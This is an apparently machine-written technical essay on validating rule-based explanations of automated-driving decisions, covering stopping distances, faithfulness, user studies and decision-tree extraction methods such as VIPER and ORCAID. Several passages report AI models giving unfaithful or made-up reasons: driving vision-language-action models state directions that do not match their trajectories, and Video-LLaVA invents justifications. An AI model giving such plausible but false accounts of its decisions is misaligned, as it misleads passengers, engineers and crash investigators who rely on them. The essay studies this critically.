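# Assurance and validation of rule-based explanations for safety-critical autonomous driving

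## What a rule explanation of a driving decision is

A rule explanation accounts for an automated vehicle's action, such as braking, yielding or changing lane, with a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, the system takes this action". *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines explanations more broadly, as any intelligible piece of information that serves as a reason, or part of one, for an event, which would include a heat map laid over a camera image. A rule is more definite than a heat map because anyone can test it by looking for a case where the conditions hold but the system does not take the action.

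Passengers, engineers and crash investigators want such explanations. Omeiza and colleagues describe the Molly problem, a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it. A record of what the car had detected, and of the road rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause. The record helps only if it is correct, and a rule can be wrong in more than one way.

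The rule "if a pedestrian is at the crossing and the crossing is less than 30 m away, brake" has two predicates, or conditions that the vehicle has to check using its sensors. A camera produces pixels and a lidar (a laser scanner) measures distances to points, so software has to infer from these whether there is a person, whether the person is at the crossing, and how far away the crossing is.

### From sensors to trajectory

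In the traditional design, separate modules handle driving in stages. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) lists four: perception finds the road surface and the objects on it, localisation works out where the vehicle is, planning decides where it should go and how it should behave, and control carries out the planned motion. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides planning into picking a route, picking a manoeuvre, and finding a drivable, collision-free path for that manoeuvre. Planning produces a trajectory, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as either a list of points for the vehicle to reach at set future times or a profile of speed and curvature.

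The crossing rule applies naturally to the step where the software picks the manoeuvre. By then, perception has produced a list of objects with their types and positions, so the planner can check whether a pedestrian is at the crossing, and "brake" is one of its options.

In this design, a perception error degrades every later stage. Many developers have therefore moved to end-to-end driving, in which one neural network maps sensor data to a trajectory. Such a network may contain only learned numbers, with no variable that stands for "pedestrian at the crossing". To state the rule about that network, someone has to supply the predicates from outside, for example by running a separate pedestrian detector or labelling recorded scenes by hand. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that errors are also harder to trace in a single network than in a modular system.

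Deployed systems can fall in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driverless taxi system whose learned components pass numerical codes to one another but also output explicit objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. A separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories that the generative model produces. In such a system, a rule can also refer to the explicit objects or act as a check on a finished trajectory.

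### Four kinds of rule explanation

In the simplest case, the rule is the program that runs. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has handwritten logic for crossings, which Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk* presents as a flowchart. If a pedestrian is anywhere on a crossing without traffic lights, the vehicle slows, stops once, waits a few seconds and resumes when its planned path is clear. The technical page for the same module, Autoware's *Crosswalk*, describes conditions that the flowchart omits. The code compares the time the vehicle needs to reach the likely collision point with the time the pedestrian needs, and it plans a stop only when the two are close. An optional setting cancels the stop if it would require braking harder than a set limit. Someone who had read only the flowchart would expect a stop in those cases too. So even when the program consists of rules, the version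 short enough to read is a summary, and it can be inaccurate.

Where the driving model is a neural network, engineers can train a surrogate, which is a simple model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the network. They record what the network does in many situations, fit the tree to those records, and read rules off its branches, one of which might be the crossing rule. *ORCAID* (2026) applies this approach to policies that a computer learned by trial and error. Its rules are "oblique", meaning that a single condition can combine several variables, such as distance and speed. The vehicle does not run the surrogate, though. The surrogate's fidelity is the rate at which its outputs match the network's. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that it is hard to quantify how far surrogates represent the models they stand in for.

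A rule can also explain a single decision. For example, a program that probes the network might report that the presence of a pedestrian and their distance from the vehicle were enough to make it brake at 14:03. This implies that the model would still brake if those two facts stayed the same but the weather, the oncoming traffic or the colour of the pedestrian's coat changed. The rule may not be useful elsewhere, even one street away. Its precision is how often the decision holds when the rule applies, and its coverage is how often the rule applies.

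Finally, the model may state its reason in words. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a planned trajectory, so the same system that brakes can output "braking for the pedestrian at the crossing". This kind of explanation is the easiest to read but the least closely tied to the decision, because the text is just another output of the network. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the direction that two such models stated, left or right, with the side on which their trajectories ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Whether a stated reason can be trusted at all seems to depend heavily on the model.

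### A true rule that is unsafe at 60 km/h

Suppose that a model brakes exactly when the two predicates of the crossing rule hold, and never earlier. As a description of the model the rule is then perfect. Whether the vehicle stops in time is a matter of arithmetic. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* covers some ground before the brakes bite and some more while they work, so its stopping distance is

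*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *t* is the delay and *a* the deceleration. Let the delay be 0.5 s and the deceleration 6 m/s². From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) the vehicle travels 6.9 m during the delay and 16.1 m under braking, about 23 m in all, and stops with 7 m to spare. From 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) the two parts are 8.3 m and 23.1 m, about 31.5 m together. A vehicle that starts to react at 30 m is still doing roughly 15 km/h when it reaches the crossing. The rule stops being good enough at about 58 km/h, and nothing in its wording gives that away, because it has no condition on speed.

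This example separates three easily confused questions: whether the rule accurately describes the model, whether its predicates accurately describe the road, and whether the action is safe.

For the rule to be true of the model, the model must brake whenever its inputs satisfy both predicates. A network trained on recordings of human drivers could instead have learned to brake when the car ahead brakes, which often has the same result at crossings, but it would then drive on when there is no car ahead. The word "if" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, the rule is true of a second model that brakes at 45 m when it is going fast, and that model is safe at 60 km/h. Most people will read the rule as "if and only if", so anyone who checks it has to settle first which reading is intended.

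The vehicle relies on perception to judge whether a rule's predicates are true, and perception can be wrong. According to Autoware's documentation, it sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, which can make the vehicle stop suddenly. Missing a real pedestrian is worse. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite work in which pedestrian detection was biased towards missing children and people with darker skin. If the vehicle misses a pedestrian and drives on, the log will contain no violation, because the software judged the rule's first condition to be false and so the rule did not apply. Distances can be wrong as well. At 50 km/h the margin is 7 m, so a vehicle that estimates the crossing to be 30 m away when it is 22 m away will stop about a metre too late.

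A rule can fail even with a faithful model and flawless sensors, because safety also depends on physics and on other road users. Higher speed or a slippery surface can make the stopping distance too long. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s² of braking, stopping from 50 km/h takes 31 m, including the half-second delay. The rule can also take effect too late, because "less than 30 m" includes a pedestrian who first appears at 10 m. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car, and remarks that "milliseconds really matter". If a pedestrian appears 10 m ahead of a vehicle doing 50 km/h, the vehicle travels nearly 7 m during the half-second delay. It then brakes, as the rule requires, but still reaches the pedestrian at about 45 km/h.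 Slowing down earlier because the view was blocked would have helped, and Autoware has an optional feature that does this.

The safety question therefore cannot be answered until the conditions are specified. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a system is supposed to drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules on automated driving, identifies defining this domain as one of the rules' main requirements for manufacturers. In a domain of dry roads and speeds up to 50 km/h, the crossing rule's 30 m threshold is adequate for a pedestrian who is already in view. If the domain also includes a road with a 60 km/h limit, the threshold is no longer adequate, even though the model and the rule have not changed.

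### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system and its specification suit the intended real-world use. If the specification of a braking function is the crossing rule, engineers can verify the function completely, perhaps by mathematical proof, and the vehicle will still hit people at 60 km/h. Engineers should catch this during validation, when they ask where the rule's 30 m came from and what roads the vehicle will drive on.

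Assurance is the broader term. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance in this sense always applies to a particular claim, which the standard defines as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a well-defined property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "The system brakes for pedestrians" falls well short of this definition because it states no limits, period or conditions. A much closer example is "On dry roads, at up to 50 km/h, the vehicle stops before the crossing in at least X% of cases where a pedestrian is waiting there".

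The same standard distinguishes a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. This distinction helps show what a rule contributes. Someone might argue that the vehicle will stop for Molly because the model obeys the crossing rule, the predicates will be true when she is there, and braking at 30 m is enough. This argument is valid, but a proof about the model establishes only the first premise. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, needs all three.

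### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for models that process language, and it applies to driving with little change. "I braked for the pedestrian" is a very plausible explanation, but it is unfaithful if the model was responding to the brake lights ahead. Such an explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one, perhaps because the pedestrian would still justify braking, and a good reason for an action sounds just like its cause.

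Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since people who already understood the model would not need any. Driving instructors who rate the crossing rule as sensible are measuring its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Comparing the model's reasons with a good driver's does not help either, because an explanation also has to work for the model's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that their designers call inherently interpretable, and Autoware's flowchart supports their view that this label needs checking.

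Rules are still useful because both people and computers can check them. A person can read a rule in a few seconds and object to it, for example because it lacks a condition on speed. Kuznietsov and colleagues list the possibility of verifying formal safety claims among the advantages of designs built from decision trees and rules, and heat maps can't be verified in this way. There is also some evidence that explanations help people find faults. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) reports a study of a classifier with a hidden flaw, which was that obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its judgement of whether the car could turn right. Of the 20 participants who saw counterfactual explanations (small changes to the image that flip the model's output), 65% discovered the flaw, compared with none of the 20 who saw no explanations.

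Those explanations came from changing the input and observing what the model did, which ties them to its behaviour. Zablocki rates them as faithful but only moderately easy to understand, and rates the explanations in words that some driving models produce as easy to understand but not faithful. A readable explanation may even do harm if it is unfaithful. *State over Tokens* (2025), which discusses the step-by-step reasoning text of language models, warns that text resembling careful deliberation can raise people's trust without giving them grounds for it.

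Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg call it a "unicorn" and suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, by asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model or region of its inputs. For the crossing rule, that region could be daytime crossings with a clear view, at speeds up to 50 km/h.

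## Deciding what the explanation has to show, and to whom

How faithful a rule has to be depends on what someone will do with it. An engineer who reads "braking because a pedestrian is at the crossing" can spend a week checking whether it is right, but a passenger who reads the same rule has only a few seconds to check it by looking out of the window.

### Users who have time to check

An engineer looking for faults has to decide what to change, such as the training data, the perception software or the planner. This can take days or weeks, and the engineer can rerun the recorded scene as often as necessary. A wrong explanation leads the engineer to change the wrong thing, and the fault stays in the vehicle.

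Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, discuss an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which a model learned by trial and error to follow another car, choosing at each moment to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Cui and colleagues computed Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Forward speeds and the distance between the cars mattered most, while sideways speeds hardly mattered. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore remove the sideways speeds from the model's inputs. That looks risky, because sideways speed will score low in any test where the car ahead stays in its lane, but the vehicle needs it when another car cuts in. Before deleting an input, an engineer needs to know in which situations it is unimportant.

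A safety assessor decides whether a vehicle may go into service within its operational design domain. The work takes months, and a mistake affects the whole fleet. A correct explanation of why the vehicle stopped on one occasion is little help, because the assessor has to judge stops that have not happened yet. Overall accident figures are not enough either. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) point out in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* that a vehicle might have fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones.

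A crash investigator has weeks or years to establish what happened and who is responsible. A wrong explanation may blame the wrong party and leave the fault in every other vehicle that runs the same software. Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the inquiry into three phases for the Molly problem, in which a vehicle hits a girl crossing the road and there are no witnesses. The investigator asks whether the vehicle obeyed the speed limit, detected her and braked before the impact, whether it registered at the impact that it had hit someone and stopped, and whether it alerted the emergency services afterwards. They propose a log that pairs each action with its explanation. They also cite a survey of 296 people, in which 97% expected the software to be aware of the collision and 94% expected it to stop the car at the scene.

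Molly will not appear in such a log if the software failed to detect her, so the investigator also needs evidence from outside the explanation, such as raw sensor recordings or marks on the road.

Courts also need an explanation they can compare with a standard of behaviour. Reed and colleagues argue that when lawyers ask why a failure happened, they want to know what ought to have happened. A human driver can say what they saw and intended, and a court can compare that account with reasonable care. Machine-learned if-then rules contain no intentions, and they may be too numerous or too strange for anyone to make that comparison. Even a faithful condition about the colour value of one pixel is useless for this purpose, but "pedestrian at the crossing" is much better because traffic law uses the same concept.

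### Users who have seconds

A remote operator supervises driverless vehicles from elsewhere and decides whether to step in. The operator can take a few minutes to answer if the vehicle has stopped, but not if it is moving. If the explanation is wrong, the operator may approve a dangerous manoeuvre or override a safe one. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, suggest that operators who know about perception errors would be better at recognising when to take control, though their experiment tested only passengers.

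In a "Level 3" vehicle, the driver may do other things while the system drives but has to take over when asked. The driver then usually has a few seconds to work out what is wrong and what to do about it, and a misleading explanation could direct their attention to the wrong part of the road. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which drivers reacted faster but took over less well with four seconds' warning than with seven.

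It is unclear whether giving drivers a reason helps them take over faster. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports a simulator study in which 64 people used either a basic interface or one that gave explanations, and the explanations did not significantly reduce takeover time. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues explained deliberate attacks on a Level 3 system to drivers. Their preliminary results suggest that the benefit varied with the type of attack.

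Speech is also too slow to explain emergency braking as it happens. "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes nearly three seconds to say at an ordinary pace, and the vehicle in the crossing example needs only about 2.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose that explanations of sudden obstacles should arrive within milliseconds, reports of what the vehicle has detected within seconds, and reports of its longer-term plans within minutes. A computer may be able to produce an explanation within milliseconds, but a person can't read one that quickly.

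A passenger decides whether to sit still, press an emergency button if there is one, or avoid such vehicles in future. A wrong explanation can cause a pointless emergency stop, or keep a passenger calm while the vehicle does something dangerous. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that live explanations would let passengers monitor safety. They illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S misread the limit as 85 mph and accelerated. A passenger who received a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" might have intervened.

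Here the explanation accurately reflects the vehicle's reasoning, but the speed limit it relies on is wrong for the road. The passenger can notice the error because the message includes the number. "Adjusting to the speed limit" would be just as faithful but wouldn't help the passenger notice it. Some passengers cannot check either message against the road. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision people, one of whom said of a driverless car that "you're throwing all your trust in it".

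### Matching the claim to the use

These users need different claims, and the crossing rule can express at least four.

A rule can be true of a single decision, meaning that the vehicle braked on that occasion because of a pedestrian. It can also be true throughout a region of inputs, so that the vehicle brakes whenever the rule's conditions hold in, say, daylight at up to 50 km/h. A set of such rules can be true of the whole policy, the model's complete mapping from situations to actions. A rule can also be safe to act on, meaning that a person or program that relies on it will not cause harm by doing so.

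A rule can hold throughout a region without explaining every decision in it. For example, a model that brakes at every crossing, occupied or empty, always obeys the crossing rule, but pedestrians have no effect on whether it stops. An investigator who used the rule to explain a particular stop would wrongly attribute that stop to the pedestrian.

| Use | Claim needed | Evidence that could support it |
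|---|---|---|
| Engineer tracing a fault | True for this decision, then throughout a region around it | Reruns of the scene with one condition changed; a search for nearby inputs on which the rule fails |
| Assessor judging one behaviour, such as braking at crossings | True throughout a stated region, and safe to act on there | A proof or a statistical bound for the region; scenario tests that measure whether the vehicle stops in time |
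| Assessor relying on a rule set in place of the model | True of the whole policy | Rules that are the running program, or a proof that they match the model everywhere; fidelity on samples gives only an estimate |
| Crash investigator | True for this decision, with premises that were true of the road | Replay of the logged inputs through the same software version; sensor recordings and physical traces |
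| Remote operator | Safe to act on | A live view that does not depend on the vehicle's own object list; trials that include false explanations |
| Driver taking over | Safe to act on | Simulator trials that measure the speed and quality of takeovers |
| Passenger with no controls | True for this decision | Tests before release on the kinds of decision that the vehicle will explain |
| Passenger with a stop button | Safe to act on | Trials that count missed dangers and needless stops |

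Drivers and passengers have the least time to assess an explanation, but they need it to support the most demanding claim. When they act on it, they rely on the model, the sensors and the physics all at once. They can check hardly any of this themselves, so someone else has to check it beforehand.

### Where rules can serve

Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 publications from a September 2023 search and identified five ways explainable AI contributes to safe driving. Rules can be used in four of them, but they express a different claim in each.

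Interpretable design means that people can follow how the driving model itself turns inputs into outputs, as with a small decision tree. This suits the assessor best, since the rules being assessed are the ones the vehicle runs. However, experts must do a lot of work to define useful manoeuvres and conditions, and Kuznietsov and colleagues add that analysing even these systems takes expertise in AI that many users lack.

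Interpretable surrogate models suit engineers. For example, Mishra and colleagues used a decision tree to explain a learned route planner to students and experts, and found their visual presentation more effective than text. But Kuznietsov and colleagues say that surrogates cannot formally guarantee safety, so an assessor cannot approve a vehicle based on a surrogate alone.

In interpretable monitoring, a readable model checks the main system's output while the vehicle is driving. Most planning monitors in the review are decision trees that score the safety of a proposed action. Their rules don't have to be faithful to the planner, because they are used to assess whether the action is safe, not to explain why the planner chose it. However, a rule that is too simple will let unsafe actions through. Schmidt and colleagues trained a verifiable tree for this purpose but evaluated it only on lane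 changes.

In interpretable safety validation, engineers test the vehicle before release against difficult behaviour by other road users, which readable algorithms generate. The rules here describe that behaviour, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in, often in a logic that can express timing. The review found only five works on this approach.

The fifth contribution, auxiliary explanations, consists of by-products of the model's computation, such as heat maps. Rules add little here, because putting a model's stated reason into if-then form does not make it a more faithful account of how the model reached its decision.

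Kuznietsov and colleagues found that few papers tested these methods with the people they are meant to help. Only three of the papers on interpretable design included a user study, and none of the papers on monitoring or auxiliary explanations did.

### What people do with wrong explanations

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort cases by whether the action and the explanation are correct. A correct explanation of a wrong action is valuable because it helps engineers find the fault. The worst case is a wrong action with a wrong explanation, since nobody learns that anything needs fixing.

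Atakishiyev and colleagues illustrated this by showing six driving clips to Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. It answered ordinary questions well. But when they asked why a car was turning left, though it was turning right, the model replied that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. When a car drove through a red light, the model explained that the light was turning green. Six hand-picked clips cannot show how often this happens. More fundamentally, Video-LLaVA was not driving, so even its correct answers were guesses about another system's decisions. They are evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness. The researchers recommend that an explanation system give no explanation rather than a convincing but false one. This is sensible, but it requires a way to detect false explanations.

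*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest direct test of wrong explanations. In the study, 232 people in the United States watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each participant saw nine scenarios three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. An accurate explanation might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". A second version gave the wrong reason, replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. A third also gave the wrong action, announcing that the car was merging right when it was slowing down.

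Satisfaction with the explanation fell from 6.4 out of 10 when it was accurate to 3.1 when it gave a wrong reason and 2.2 when it also misstated the action. Across the same three conditions, the share of ratings in which people preferred to rely on the vehicle rather than take control fell from 37% to 24% to 16%, and confidence in the vehicle's driving ability fell from 5.2 to 3.7 to 2.8. Kaufman and colleagues call the drop in confidence surprising because the driving never changed, but it seems fairly reasonable, since someone who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian has grounds to doubt the vehicle's perception.

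These errors were easy to catch because participants could see the road and saw every scenario in all three versions. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so "accurate" meant that the words matched the scene. The study did not test an explanation that cites a pedestrian who really is crossing when the model braked for some other reason. A passenger could not detect that error by watching the road.

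Omeiza and colleagues studied what happens when vague wording hides perception errors. A tree-based model generated the explanations, with handwritten rules as a fallback, and the researchers then edited them. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the vehicle gave vague explanations, calling a red light a "traffic sign" and a cyclist a "vehicle". The vehicles on the other two rides gave specific explanations. One misidentified something in 1 of its 22 explanations, and the other did so in 12 of 24. None of the errors affected the driving.

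| Mean rating, from 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious in the ride with 50% errors than in either of the others. They felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right. But the vague explanations would have sounded much the same if the vehicle's perception had been wrong half the time, so the passengers' calm was not evidence that it was working. A manufacturer that chose its wording by passenger comfort would have little reason to prefer the specific explanations.

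Recent work on passengers still relies largely on this kind of measure. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared rational, emotional and no explanations by asking 270 participants about satisfaction, perceived risk, trust, emotional experience and intention to use. A false explanation could score well on all five. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a language model that explains why the car is slowing for a traffic light and adds "Your safety is my top priority!", which contains no condition that anyone could check. The paper's qualitative evaluation found that the explanations added little for minor speed changes.

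### Whether explanations reduce risk

A more ambitious case for explanations is that they can prevent collisions. *Explain It for Safety*, by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, describes a car, A, that suddenly meets an obstacle. It can brake and still hit the obstacle, steer into the posts at the roadside, or swerve into the oncoming lane, where car B is approaching. B could make room, but it aims to keep its speed and believes the edge of its lane is slippery. The paper treats this as a game-theoretic conflict, in which each car could achieve its goals if it controlled the other, but no joint plan achieves the goals of both. If A explains its situation, B may give way.

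Schwammberger and colleagues set out how designers could test this idea for a given conflict. The designers list the outcomes that would be safe enough, work out what kinds of road user B might be, identify the kinds for which the risk remains too high, and ask whether an ideal explanation would change what B does. If B is a car certified to help others, it would probably make room, but an uncertified car might not. An ideal explanation requires that A knows its own beliefs and intentions, that B can absorb the message without contradiction, and that explaining takes no time. Schwammberger and colleagues say that designers must replace these assumptions with realistic requirements, and they leave a user study for later.

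For human recipients, the assumption about time is the hardest to replace. Two cars approaching each other, both at 50 km/h, close the gap between them by more than 80 m during a three-second sentence. Schwammberger and colleagues therefore favour short messages, such as "Don't merge!" for a cyclist who is about to join the road. Such a message may well prevent a collision, but it is a warning that leaves out the reason. The argument for explanations is stronger between two automated vehicles, because they can exchange the reason almost instantly.

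Some evidence suggests that explanations help human drivers too. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Koo and colleagues in which people drove more safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, although they preferred to hear only why. Omeiza and colleagues cite work by Kunze and colleagues in which a display of the system's uncertainty, which gives drivers a reason to watch the road, improved takeovers.

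*When2Talk* (2026) reports from earlier research that giving reasons can increase trust compared with describing the action alone, but some of that trust is probably unearned. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended not to notice when explanations were wrong and to believe the system anyway. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some experiments and increased it in others.

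These results are consistent with each other if people discount explanations they can see are wrong and accept the rest. Kaufman's participants could see the pedestrian, but the driver of car B may be unable to see A's obstacle. If A has mistaken a shadow for a fallen crate, a persuasive explanation sends B onto a slippery verge unnecessarily. A fair trial of explanations as a safety measure would therefore include false ones and count how often people make way for an obstacle that is not there.

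## Extracting rules from a trained driving policy

A neural network trained to drive does not provide explicit rules that engineers can check. Engineers can obtain rules from a surrogate model that approximates the network, such as a decision tree, in which each path from the root to a leaf is an if-then rule. Together, the paths cover every situation that the tree's inputs can describe, so a tree could support a claim about the whole policy if it matched the network closely enough.

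### Building the surrogate

To extract a decision tree from a network that handles pedestrian crossings in a simulator, engineers first choose the inputs the tree may use, such as speed, distance to the crossing and whether a pedestrian is there. This choice can greatly affect how closely the tree matches the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that steer simulated drones. The trees matched the networks' actions 78.2% of the time when they used the drones' raw observations, and 97.9% of the time when they used hand-designed inputs such as the distance to the nearest target. A poor choice of inputs can also hide the cause of an action. If the network brakes because the car ahead brakes, and the tree has no input for the car ahead, the tree will probably split on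 the pedestrian instead and still match the network on most frames.

The engineers then run the network and record its inputs and action at each moment. A standard algorithm called CART fits a tree to these records. It tries many questions, such as "is the crossing less than 30 m away?", and keeps the one that best separates braking from not braking. It then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until the groups are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a set depth.

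A tree fitted only once tends to go wrong when it drives. If it brakes slightly later than the network, it will be 15 m from the crossing at a speed the network never had there. The records contain no example of what to do in that state, so the next error is likely to be bigger. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) counters this build-up with DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), an algorithm published by Ross and colleagues in 2011. The engineers let the tree drive in the simulator, run the network on each state the tree reached, add the network's actions to the data and fit a new tree. They repeat the loop and keep the tree that performs best.

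The loop requires a simulator and a network that can be queried any number of times, so an outside assessor who has only driving logs cannot run it.

### VIPER

Much later work builds on VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. DAgger in its plain form treats all disagreements between tree and network alike. VIPER gives more weight to states in which a mistake would be expensive. It relies on a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the network afterwards. The weight of a state is

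*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the value of the network's own choice and the second term is the value of the worst available action. If the only options are to brake or to carry on, the weight is small on an empty road, where needless braking costs a few seconds, and large just before an occupied crossing. VIPER samples its training data in proportion to these weights before it fits each tree.

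Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting disagreements between policies is not enough. A policy starts in the middle of a corridor, with a large prize down a turning near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The best policy goes left and takes the turning. A count of disagreements with the best policy would rank a policy that always goes left, which differs only at the turning but wins nothing, above one that always goes right, which differs at nearly every step but wins almost the full amount.

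VIPER is designed to produce a tree that performs well, which is slightly different from a tree that explains the network. If two actions are equally good, VIPER doesn't penalize the tree for choosing a different one from the network, but the tree then misrepresents the network's behavior. The weights also come from the network's estimates, or from estimates derived from them, so a danger that the network underestimates will get too little weight.

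The first test was the video game Pong. The network played from screen images, while the tree used seven numbers describing the motion of the ball and paddle. After 80 rounds of ten recorded games each, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that got a perfect score. Unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

Small trees are useful because a solver, a program that either proves a statement or returns a counterexample, can handle them quickly. Bastani and colleagues verified different properties on different systems:

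- For Pong, they computed how far the inputs could move before the tree changed its action. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For a neural network with the same seven inputs, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.
- For a simplified Pong with known physics, they tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one node to correct this, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses.
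- For a cart that balances a pole, they proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten time steps and with simplified physics.

### ORCAID

Each split in VIPER's trees uses one input, and in most of these tests the trees select from a short list of actions. Driving also requires continuous outputs, such as how hard to brake, and the right moment to brake depends on speed and distance together. *ORCAID* addresses both limitations.

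ORCAID first runs the network and groups the states it visits into clusters, so that thousands of near-identical frames don't outweigh a rare event. It then picks clusters at random, adds noise to their centres and records the network's action at each new point, so that the surrogate's training data includes some states slightly off the usual path.

Next, ORCAID splits the data along slanted planes. In the crossing example, with the same delay and braking as before, the stopping distance rises from about 16 m at 40 km/h to 31.5 m at 60 km/h. A single slanted condition, "distance is less than 2.8 × speed − 16" (in metres and metres per second), stays within a metre of the correct threshold over that range. A tree that tests speed and distance separately approximates the line with a staircase, and needs about eight steps to be as accurate. To find a good plane, ORCAID draws many at random through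 recorded states, measures how well linear formulas fit the data on either side, and keeps the best. If the error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the plane.

Each leaf holds a linear formula for every output, and ORCAID drops from each formula any input that makes little difference. It then merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both nearly as well as two did. For Mountain Car, a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only two rules remain. One sets the acceleration to 0.8*x* + 0.4 and the other to 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9, where *x* is position and *v* is velocity.

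Finally, ORCAID lets the surrogate act, keeps the states in which its action differs widely from the network's, and refits the surrogate. For a simulated swimmer, a surrogate of depth two earned 90% of the network's reward with this loop and 72% without it, but for a pendulum the loop made no difference.

The paper tests ORCAID on nine control tasks, with nine runs of each. The table compares it with Cubist, an older method that also puts linear formulas in its rules, and with ordinary decision trees. Reward is a percentage of the network's reward, error is the mean squared difference from the network's actions (in thousandths), and size is roughly the number of conditions and coefficients.

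| Task | Reward: ORCAID / Cubist / tree | Error: ORCAID / Cubist / tree | Size: ORCAID / Cubist / tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 / 97 / 99 | 17 / 22 / 20 | 24 / 49 / 185 |
| Pendulum | 92 / 95 / 93 | 24 / 21 / 37 | 59 / 250 / 1,625 |
| Lunar Lander | 90 / 88 / 39 | 71 / 64 / 102 | 316 / 1,161 / 4,099 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 / 82 / 85 | 15 / 8 / 7 | 19 / 27 / 848 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 / 69 / 5 | 12 / 12 / 42 | 146 / 1,595 / 4,147 |
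| Reacher | 80 / 81 / 56 | 3 / 2 / 7 | 457 / 4,820 / 3,328 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 101 / 95 | 59 / 36 / 58 | 62 / 2,761 / 2,384 |
| Hopper | 89 / 86 / 17 | 51 / 46 / 56 | 720 / 850 / 4,238 |
| Half Cheetah | 78 / 85 / 47 | 51 / 42 / 72 | 3,215 / 7,500 / 6,032 |

None of these is a driving task. Mountain Car has a car in it, but no road and no other traffic.

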